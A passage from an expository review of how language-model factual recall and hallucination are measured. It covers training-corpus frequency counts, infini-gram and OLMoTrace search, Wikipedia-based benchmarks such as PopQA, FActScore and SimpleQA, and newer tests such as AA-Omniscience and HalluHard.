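Frequency alone did not determine which facts a model knew. Between one training snapshot and the next, the largest model learned some facts with ten or fewer shared passages and forgot others with more than a thousand.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, applied the same entity linker as Kandpal's group to the training corpora of Pythia, OLMo 2 and a third open family. Every model was more accurate on subjects that its corpus mentioned more often, but accuracy also depended on which name the question used. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a pilot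 test, 23.7% of question pairs that differed only in the name got one right answer and one wrong answer. A model can therefore be less accurate under one of a person's names than a count combining all of them would suggest.

Nishida and colleagues also dropped every combination of a fact and a name that had a zero count, which left 4,284 of 30,560 combinations for the Pile. For OLMo 2, they linked only a random tenth of the documents. A person who appears in five documents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being missing from such a sample, so a zero count there is very weak evidence that the person is absent from the full training data.

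*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect of name frequency. It gave an OLMo 3 model documents to read and compared the model's accuracy when the documents used real names and when they used invented ones. If familiarity helped, replacing the real names should have lowered accuracy more for documents with common names. The correlation between name frequency and the loss of accuracy was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.03. This is weak evidence about recall because the answers were in the documents, but it does suggest that the average frequency of single names is a poor predictor.

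### Searching for exact wording

To check whether the corpus contains a particular sentence, which a count of names cannot show, researchers use an index such as infini-gram. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes building this index for corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

The index stores the text and an alphabetical list of all the places where a match could begin. Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". Starting from each word and reading to the end gives six strings, which sort as follows:

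1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

All the strings that begin with "the" are now next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last to know that "the" occurs twice. It finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. The index stores each string as a pointer to where it starts in the text. Each token takes two bytes for the text and five for the pointer, so 5 trillion tokens need about 35 terabytes. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Users can also search for documents that contain several phrases at once, such as "Dante" and "Florence".

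Ai2's OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to search for parts of an OLMo 2 model's answer in all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the model, including those from the later stages of training. From each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It discards runs that lie inside longer ones, keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents that contain each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

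Short matches are weak evidence of a reference, because new writing often repeats existing phrases. The *Infini-gram* study compared human-written documents with 360 billion tokens of other text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily. At half of the positions in the human-written documents, at least the previous six tokens appeared in the same order in the other text. OLMoTrace searches a corpus almost 13 times as large, so chance matches there should be longer.

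No fixed length separates chance matches from copied text, because a match on rare words is stronger evidence of copying than a match on common ones. OLMoTrace therefore multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the smallest product. If tokens came in random order, a run of six common tokens, each making up one-fiftieth of the corpus, would occur about 300 times in 4.6 trillion tokens. A run of three tokens that each occur once in a million would be expected about 0.000005 times, so even one match would be surprising. Real words don't come in random order, so the product makes set phrases and full names look more surprising than they are. Ranking runs by length instead led to less relevant documents being retrieved.

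For a factual claim, the matching run of text should contain the subject, the answer and the relation between them. In one of Ai2's examples, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the whole clause occurs in the corpus. A match on "was built for the 1962" would be nearly as long but would omit the building. Even the full match shows only that somebody wrote the clause. The source may be wrong, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as supporting evidence or as the cause of the output. Searching for the model's own words also favours its answer, because if the model gives a wrong date, the search can miss a passage with the right one.

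### "Not found" and "not there"

Lena Corti is an invented poet who was born in Florence. Her birthplace appears in three documents in the corpus, and a user tries three searches.

| Passage in the corpus | "Lena Corti was born in Florence" | "Lena Corti" and "Florence" in one document | "Corti" and either "Florence" or "Firenze" in one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay: "Lena Corti never left the Tuscan capital, where she was born." | Not found | Not found | Not found |
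| A table in a festival programme: "Corti, L. – Firenze – 1931" | Not found | Not found | Found |
| An Italian article: "Lena Corti nacque a Firenze." | Not found | Not found | Found |

The first two searches return nothing, although a model could have learned the fact from any of these passages. The third finds two of them, along with every document about another Corti in Florence. Gottesman and colleagues measured this trade-off on their Wikipedia corpus. When they searched for the exact standard name of a person, place or thing, 84% of the deepest set of results were about it. When they also searched for its other names and ignored capitalization, the share fell to 27%. Their labelled index stayed above 97%, but labelling takes a lot of computation, and they have labelled only Wikipedia.

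Testing a search on passages known to be in the corpus shows how often it misses. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) ran this test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share.

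Once the miss rate is known, one can work out how likely a fact is to be in the corpus when a search finds nothing. Suppose that 100 of 200 facts are in the corpus and a search misses 30 of those 100. The search then returns nothing for 130 facts, but 30 of them, or 23%, are in the corpus. An empty result is even less reliable for facts that only follow from other statements, because a search for a direct statement will not find them.

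A search can also fail in the opposite way, by finding the words of an answer in a passage that doesn't support its claim. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked models to write Python programs and collected the names of packages that the programs tried to load but that do not exist in Python's public package index. Of 73 such names from an OLMo model, 28 occurred in its training corpus. Some names of this kind referred to files in someone's own project, and others to part of another package or a program in a different language. A search would find these names, but the matching passages don't refer to installable Python packages with those names.

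The same study found that when models named the wrong university for a United States senator, C4 often contained the right one. C4 was only a stand-in for the Llama models' training data in this test, because Meta had not released that data.

### Substitutes for a secret corpus

When a model's training data is secret, an open corpus is one of several substitutes. Kandpal and colleagues estimated the number of relevant documents in GPT-3's training data by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. There was some support for this method, since ranking trivia questions by their number of relevant documents gave similar orders in five corpora, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. But most of those questions had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Two corpora can give similar rankings even if a rare fact appears in only one of them. If the fact is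 missing from OpenWebText, the scaled-up estimate is zero even if GPT-3's training data contains it.

Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain, but they measure how many people read about a subject, while a model learns from what people have written. They also apply to the whole subject rather than a particular fact. Millions may read about a film star whose primary school is named in hardly any documents, so page views will make a question about the school look easy. A dull subject with few readers may appear in many catalogues, so page views will make it look rarer in the training data than it is. In Gottesman and colleagues' comparison, page views tracked accuracy less closely than shared passages did, including for models trained on wider corpora. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of a single name stopped tracking accuracy among questions with fewer than five shared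 documents. Page views also exist only for subjects with a Wikipedia page, which are already better documented than most.

The number of hits in a web search can overstate or understate how often a fact appears in the training data. It is too high when it includes pages written after training or pages that the developer filtered out. It is too low when the model learned from a page that has since disappeared or from a book that was never online. Liu and colleagues point out that search engines also leave out results for efficiency or profit. These errors matter little for a fact with a million hits, but for a rare fact they can make the difference between two hits and none.

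The best substitute for searching the training data is to ask about events that happened after the developer finished collecting it, because the data cannot contain their results. But the published cutoff may cover only pretraining, and later training can add newer text. The data may also mention some events in advance, such as elections and tournaments. *LUMOS* (2026) asked OLMo 2 models about events after 25 March 2025, which it treats as their cutoff, and they answered 33–44% of the questions in two sets correctly. An answer can therefore be right even when the reference is missing. This method also works only for recent events, and many users ask about old and obscure ones.

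### What a count says about a single answer

Some systems do use a count to judge individual answers. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) treats a claim as a likely hallucination if its two names never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in the corpus, and then looks up documents before the model continues. This is a sensible trigger, because a false alarm costs only an unnecessary lookup. As a verdict it would often be wrong. It would reject the fact about Lena Corti if the system knew only her full name and "Florence", and it would accept the false claim that Dante died in Florence, since countless documents mention both. (He died in Ravenna.)

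A count is more useful as a prior probability, an estimate of how likely the model is to be right before anyone looks at the answer. For BLOOM-176B, the prior is about 25% at 10 documents and 55% at 10,000. *Predictable Confabulations* found that recall also depends on model size, so each model needs its own curve.

Other evidence can then change the estimate. Suppose a check passes 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers with a prior of 25%, it passes 20 right and 15 wrong, so an answer that passes has a 57% chance of being right. With a prior of 55%, it passes 44 right and 9 wrong, which raises the chance to 83%. The calculation assumes the check works equally well on rare and common facts. If a model repeats the same mistake more often when it has little training data on a fact, the 57% figure is too high.

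## What tests built from Wikipedia measure and miss

Many of the best-known tests of factual accuracy take their questions or reference answers from Wikipedia. Its text is free to download and reuse. Its articles state dates, places and names plainly, so a question often has one short answer that a program can compare with the model's. Links between articles show which person or place a sentence refers to. A sister project, Wikidata, stores many of the same facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence), and a simple template turns each triple into a question.

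Test builders also choose Wikipedia because, to measure recall, they need facts that a model has had a chance to learn. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, required Wikipedia to support every answer in FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions for models working without search. They assumed that all developers train on Wikipedia, and they dropped any question for which annotators found no supporting page. This rule makes the set a good test of recall but excludes facts without a reference.

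### Four tests

PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), contains about 14,000 questions. Its builders drew random triples from Wikidata for 16 relations, such as occupation, author and country, and ranked the subjects by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. They wanted a wide range of popularity because popular subjects dominated older question sets. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-read subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters came within about four points of GPT-3 on those 4,000, so GPT-3's larger size helped mainly with popular subjects.

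Some of PopQA's scores include a good deal of guessing. Accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and hardly changed with the subject's Wikipedia page views, probably because a name often hints at a country. PopQA also counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a reply that lists several candidates can pass.

Chatbots often write whole paragraphs, which a test of short answers does not cover. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people, all of whom had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every statement against English Wikipedia. The score of one biography is:

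score = statements that Wikipedia supports / all statements in the biography

A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it writes, so abstaining carries no penalty. ChatGPT scored 58% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. Statements near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because training text repeats basic details such as nationality more often, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

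People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, the set OpenAI later used for its open-rubric experiment (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each writer linked to a web page that supported the answer, and could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently. It stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed and the links came from at least two websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

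The earlier example of a rare fact, that KVOS-TV was the American station that first aired *To Serve and Protect*, comes from SimpleQA. Under the two-website rule, even a fact this obscure had to appear on at least two sites. A developer may have left one or both out of the training corpus, but SimpleQA contains no facts found on only one website.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all its answers were dates. The table shows how the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed as the set shrank. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

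| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
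| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Accepting a range raised the score by 1.9 points without any improvement in the model. Under the old rules, the grader rejected a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

The step that removed questions from restricted sites matters more here. It cut 809 questions, 30% of those left at that stage. Haas and colleagues point out that only a few websites may hold the answer to such a niche question. If those sites keep AI companies out, a model may never have seen the answer. Removing these questions respects the publishers' wishes and makes the set a cleaner test of recall, but it probably also removes many of the questions most likely to lack a reference.

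### What the questions leave out

Other websites copy Wikipedia, and developers value it as training text, so a model probably sees a fact from a Wikipedia page more than once. None of these tests counts the copies, which would require searching each model's training data. The best indirect evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that frontier models could supply nearly all of the Wikipedia facts tested when given the original context. The share was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones. When the models answered without that context, the gap often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

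When a frontier model gets an obscure Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually failed to recall the fact rather than lacked a reference for it. This limits what a higher score on such a test can show. Longer reasoning may reduce errors by helping the model recall stored facts, but it cannot recover facts the model never stored.

Subjects with a page are also a biased sample of the things people write and ask about. For *KE-MHISTO*, Graciotti, Piano and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the people, places and works named in nineteenth-century music journals. Wikidata had no entry for 30% of those in the English journals and 28% of those in the Italian ones. Graciotti and colleagues based their questions on Wikipedia passages so that models would have had a chance to learn the answers. As a result, even a test designed around little-known subjects left out the ones with no entry.

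A page can also omit a true fact about its subject. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that annotators had marked as unsupported, all from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search. Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Seven were missing from the page, including a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Three were annotators' mistakes, typically because the information was on a different page, and one came from an error in Wikipedia itself. The other six were matters of opinion or irrelevant. So fewer than half of the 30 statements were demonstrably false, but all of them lowered the score.

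Published questions can also leak into later training data, since anyone can copy a test and its answers onto another website. Cheng and colleagues keep half of their questions private to guard against overfitting, though this precaution doesn't show that leakage has raised any model's score. Comparing each model's accuracy on the public and private halves could reveal a leak, but their published table averages the two.

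### Errors in the reference answers

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA by having a third person answer 1,000 of its questions. The grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. In 15 cases the grader was mistaken, and in 13 the third person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimate that the benchmark has an error rate of about 3%. One faulty question asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, for which reputable sources give different dates. Another asked what year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the car was displayed in both 2014 and 2015.

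Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. Their standard was stricter, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Their selection of the 1,218 questions may also have raised the rate, because at several steps they favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. When a reference answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is marked incorrect. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and the models get half of the other 970 right. Keeping only the questions they fail leaves 485 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 3% to about 6%.

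Errors in the reference answers matter most when scores are close to the maximum. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 97%. A model could score higher only by repeating some of the errors, perhaps because it learned them from the same page. The truthful model would also have a hallucination rate of 100%, because every response not marked correct would count as a wrong answer.

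Errors in the reference answers also distort tests of confidence scores. Suppose a model answers 940 of 1,000 questions correctly and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. The grader then marks about 28 correct answers as errors, in addition to the 60 real errors. A perfect confidence score, high for all 940 correct answers and low for the rest, would appear to miss 28 of 88 errors, and its AUROC would be 0.84 instead of 1. If the model got half the questions right, a perfect score would have an AUROC of 0.99.

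Leading models now score too high on two older tests, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, for the results to distinguish between the models. On SimpleQA Verified, the best model that Haas and colleagues tested answered 55% of questions correctly from memory, so errors in the reference answers explained little of its failure rate. With search tools, models scored close to 100%, so such errors could explain most of their remaining failures.

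### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

To find out what people ask about, *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) started from WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots. It used language models to pick out proper names and discard ambiguous ones, then collected up to ten web pages about each name through Google. This left 7,919 subjects, from Nigeria to a programming tool called AHKCvJoyInterface. For 52% of them, the collected pages included none from Wikipedia.

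Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models for a paragraph about each subject and got 118,785 responses. They checked the responses against the collected pages instead of Wikipedia, using an automated version of FActScore. It splits each response into statements, retrieves passages that may be relevant to each statement, and uses a language model to judge whether the passages support it.

The collected pages supported most statements, including 93% of those from Claude 3 Haiku, 92% of those from GPT-4o and 75% of those from Mistral-7B. But many statements were trivial, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university, and Claude 3 Haiku had declined to describe 27% of the subjects. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a strict score, which gives credit only when every statement in a response is supported. On the 5,891 subjects that none of the five leading models declined, the pages supported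 95% of GPT-4o's statements, but only 40% of its paragraphs were fully supported.

Zhao and colleagues compared eight models' strict scores on subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight did worse on subjects without a page, including Command R and Command R+, which searched the web before answering. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed the largest drops. Zhao and colleagues call the decrease significant but do not give its size in their text.

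Part of the gap may come from errors in the automated checking. In a manual review covering 50 subjects, 19–27% of the statements the program had flagged as unsupported were not mistakes. The program had failed to retrieve the right passage or had misjudged it. Zhao and colleagues do not report this rate separately for subjects without a Wikipedia page. If the other pages about those subjects are less detailed, the program would raise more false alarms there, and a single false alarm is enough to reduce a paragraph's strict score from one to zero. Rarity probably also contributes, since models without search did worse on rarer names too. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of having a Wikipedia page.

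Zhao and colleagues also removed names for which they found no usable web page. Their test extends well beyond Wikipedia but still covers only subjects documented on the web.

Later studies have tested newer models without repeating this comparison. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws random entries from Wikidata, which had about 118 million in August 2025. The model must write an overview of each entry in about 200 words, including three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Each run generates new questions, so a model cannot simply memorise the test, though the facts themselves remain public.

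The grader first checks whether the response resembles the subject's Wikipedia description, then looks for the three facts. Robertson and colleagues report two rates:

- breadth hallucination rate = responses that do not match the subject / all responses except abstentions
- depth hallucination rate = requested facts that are wrong or missing / requested facts in responses that match the subject

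The evaluation covered 25 models on ten sets of 150 questions. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 65.6% after an adjustment for difficulty and partial credit for abstaining. Its breadth rate was 8% and its depth rate was 24%. Small models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, had an average breadth rate of 55%, compared with 12% for large proprietary models. The large models usually described the right subject but still got details wrong or left them out. Because the depth rate counts omissions, it overstates how often a model asserted something false.

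KGHaluBench selects subjects at random from Wikidata but skips any entry missing either a page-view count or a page length, because its difficulty formula needs both. It therefore includes obscure subjects, but not subjects without a page.

FACTS Parametric covers some newer models, but its questions are also limited to facts that Wikipedia states. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the questions correctly and declined 1.4%, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered 56% correctly and declined 13%. Leading models of 2025 therefore still made many errors on these facts, but the results don't establish whether the gap that Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 has narrowed.

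### The validation problem

The same restriction affects methods for detecting fabrications. A detector might compare a model's repeated answers, ask for its confidence or read signals inside the network. Someone who wants to use a detector on undocumented facts faces the following argument:

1. Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy only on answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.
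2. Most of these labels concern well-documented facts.
3. A detector may perform differently on undocumented facts.
4. Its measured accuracy therefore need not hold for them.

Measures such as AUROC need labels because they compare right answers with wrong ones. But a tester can get labels without a document, by multiplying numbers, inventing a bookshop or counting the chairs in a kitchen. Contradictions also provide partial labels. If a model gives two different birthdays for the same person, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the real date.

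The tests described here are consistent with the claim that most labels concern well-documented facts. PopQA, FActScore and FACTS Parametric depend on Wikipedia or Wikidata, SimpleQA requires two websites as sources, and Zhao and colleagues dropped subjects without a usable page. *HalluEntity* (2025), a test set made for detectors, labels 18,785 names and other items in biographies written by ChatGPT. Biographies are convenient because, as Min and colleagues note, their claims are specific and leave little room for debate.

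Cost is one reason for this pattern. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check each biography, even though every subject had a Wikipedia page. For a subject without a page, a checker might have to visit an archive or find a relative. Testers also struggle to show that a fact is absent from training data. Cheng and colleagues considered using such facts for their test of web search, but decided against it because training data and cutoffs differ between models. The shortage of labels reflects cost and convenience, and researchers could reduce it.

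A detector may perform differently on undocumented facts, depending on what it responds to. For example, a hypothetical detector tested on 1,000 answers might give high confidence to every answer about a famous subject and low confidence to the rest.

| Subjects | Right answers | Wrong answers | Detector's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 famous | 450 | 50 | High |
| 500 obscure | 100 | 400 | Low |

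The detector's AUROC over all 1,000 answers is 0.85, which would look respectable in a publication. But it gives every answer about an obscure subject the same confidence, so its AUROC on those answers is 0.5, no better than chance. It would therefore not help a user who asks only about undocumented subjects.

Real detectors use richer signals, but some of their success on a mixed test could come from recognising familiar subjects. On PopQA, the correlation between page views and the accuracy of the best GPT-3 model was about 0.4. *HalluEntity* also reports that some uncertainty scores were high for names and other informative words in general, which would make those scores unreliable for identifying false names.

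Graciotti and colleagues found that performance did not carry over between two sets of texts in a different task, matching names in a text to Wikidata entries. They compared their English music journals with web documents whose subjects had similar popularity, measured by page views. In the least popular group, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.70 on the web documents and 0 on the journals. Rarity alone does not explain the difference, because the journals also contain scanning errors and old-fashioned language. Tests with similar page views can therefore still differ greatly in difficulty.

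Although a detector's accuracy on documented facts need not hold for undocumented ones, some signals may carry over. For instance, the perplexity of the small Classical Chinese model described earlier was informative even about invented events, which had no reference. A researcher can reduce the uncertainty by reporting AUROC separately for common, uncommon and very rare facts. If AUROC stays level as the facts become rarer, there is some reason to expect the detector to work on undocumented ones. If it falls steadily, the average over the whole test probably overstates how well the detector would work on them.

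Tests built from Wikipedia are well suited to this kind of comparison. They are cheap to run because a program can do most of the checking. Min and colleagues used their automated checker on 6,500 biographies from 13 models, and they estimate that checking these by hand would have cost $26,000. The checker's estimates of the models' scores were within about two percentage points of human ones. Fixed sets such as PopQA are also repeatable, since every model gets the same questions and reference answers.

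Knowing that a reference exists can also be an advantage. Calderon and colleagues could separate missing knowledge from failed recall only because they had the passages that state each fact. Bang and colleagues describe SimpleQA as a test of factuality, which they distinguish from hallucination. Much of the criticism of these tests applies to treating their scores as a measure of all fabrication, not to using them as tests of recall.

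Tests built from Wikipedia can also cover rare facts by drawing on little-read pages, as the low scores on PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions and FActScore's rarest people show. But a developer who trains on a full copy of Wikipedia includes every page, however few people read it. The model therefore probably saw even the least popular facts at least once, so results on them cannot stand in for results on facts it never saw.

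## Questions with obscure, invented, private or derivable answers

A test that goes beyond Wikipedia needs another source of ground truth. Zhao and colleagues used the wider web, but could still test only subjects that someone had written about. Other testers have drawn questions from professional publications, invented things to ask about, asked about their own lives, or combined recorded facts into questions whose answers appear nowhere. (Questions that nobody has answered yet need different checks.) Results from one of these tests may not carry over to another. For example, GPT-5 got about half of the questions wrong in one and made no mistakes in another.

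### Obscure facts from professional sources

AA-Omniscience, the source of the four grades and the net score, is a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields because they account for 44% of wages in the United States and people working in them increasingly use language models.

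An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative publications. Each question needed one short answer, such as a name, date or number, and had to make sense to an expert who had never seen the source. One draft asked about the error "in the example of super.prop", which only a reader of the source page could follow. The agent changed it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using delete on super.prop. It also dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because that tests knowledge of the document rather than of Python. Jackson and colleagues tried every question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

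The models answer without search. They are told to answer only if confident and warned that a wrong answer is worse than none, but they aren't told the penalty. Another language model then compares each response with the reference answer. The first version used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose verdicts agreed with human grading more closely than those of three other candidates.

The next table gives the results of four models from November 2025. The first two columns are the published figures, and the others are calculated from them, ignoring partially correct answers.

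| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, but when it lacked the right answer it usually gave a wrong one, despite the instructions. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models, but it could answer so few questions correctly that the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's. Readers deciding whether to trust a given answer therefore also need the last column.

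Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and Jackson and colleagues concluded that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. This is true of these questions, but the testers had selected them for difficulty, and the same models would have scored above zero on easier ones. Selecting for difficulty may also have kept some faulty questions, as with SimpleQA Verified.

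Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, launched in October 2026, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

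| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Claude Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its net score of 46 leaves 22% wrong answers, or about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's two figures imply that it gives fewer correct answers than Fable, about 59%, but far fewer wrong ones, about 5%. Gemini 4 Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but its accuracy must be below 50% because it isn't among the top three for net score.

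Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it leaves out the easy questions, so the new questions cannot explain why the best net score rose from 4.8 to 54. Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna in August and changed the graders of two other tests, but together these changes moved most models by less than a point on the company's overall index. Most of the rise therefore probably reflects better models. Some of it may reflect training aimed at this style of question, which would help less with other kinds.

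Part of the new set is public, and 86 models scored almost the same on it as on the private part, with an average difference of 0.2 points. These scores are from the launch, before any model had time to learn the public questions, so they show only that the two parts are equally hard and can't yet reveal leakage.

The test also counts towards the company's Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. This partly answers OpenAI's complaint that the main evaluations give no credit for abstaining, but it also means that a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. Suppose a model has 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. Replacing one wrong answer with an abstention raises its index score by about 0.16 points. Replacing one abstention with a right answer lowers it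 by about 0.01 points, because the 22 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 31 questions it did not get right. The net score avoids this problem because each additional right answer raises it.

Every answer in AA-Omniscience comes from a published source, so a reference exists. Nobody has counted how many of those sources are in a given model's training corpus. A model's wrong answer therefore does not show whether the model never saw the fact or failed to recall it.

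### Long answers with citations

Tests of short answers do not cover the long, sourced answers that lawyers, doctors and researchers often want. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A second language model reads each conversation and adds two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, except in programming.

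An automated judge then checks a sample of the claims. It searches the web up to five times for each claim and opens whole pages and PDF files, because the excerpts in search results often leave out the relevant passage. It decides whether the cited source exists exactly as described and whether that source fully supports the claim. In one example, a model cites the real paper on SimpleQA but claims that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The claim fails because SimpleQA was designed to include only questions whose answers do not change over time.

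Fan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain at least one non-existent package, function or similar invention. Neither figure is comparable with the rate in AA-Omniscience. The results for two of the strongest models of late 2025, both using reasoning, were:

| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
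|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Opus's average but did not help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus did slightly worse on programming, though differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

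On research questions without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims cited a source that did not exist or had wrong details, and 83.9% were not supported by the source they cited. At least 45% of its claims must therefore have cited a real source that did not support them. With search, faulty references fell to 7.0% and unsupported claims to 29.5%, so a reader who checks only that a citation exists will miss most of the remaining failures. Part of Opus's lead over GPT-5.2 may come from its choice of sources. Opus cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDF files that the models could not open.

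The high rates do not mean that most of what these models wrote was false, because a true statement counts as a hallucination if its citation has the wrong year or the source supports only part of it. Many of the questions are also not obscure. One asks how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations, which any textbook on the subject explains. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half from papers with more than 1,000. When a model runs without search, the test measures how well it can cite exact sources from memory, which is hard even on topics it otherwise answers correctly.

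The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdicts on 97% of the references but only 88% of the contents, while the postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the contents. The verdicts of an older checker that read only search excerpts matched theirs on 82%. The claims all came from one field, so the judge's accuracy on legal and medical claims could differ.

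The programming questions give some evidence about the effect of rarity, because they pose similar tasks in four languages. Without reasoning, 29% of GPT-5's responses about Python contained an invention, compared with 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala, which are much less common in public code. With reasoning, the gap was narrower, at 35% for Python, 49% for Elixir and 41% for Scala. The wording of some questions also makes invention more likely. For example, one asks for five Scala libraries that perform a particular task, when five may not exist.

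In the other three fields, the rate rose during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first responses to a research question reappeared later. A model's input includes its earlier responses, so getting the same reference twice in one conversation is weak evidence that it is real.

### Things that do not exist

A tester can also make up the subject of a question. If the tester invents a bookshop called Storyhouse, any description of its stock is a fabrication. The tester doesn't need to search the training corpus, except to check that the name doesn't belong to something real.

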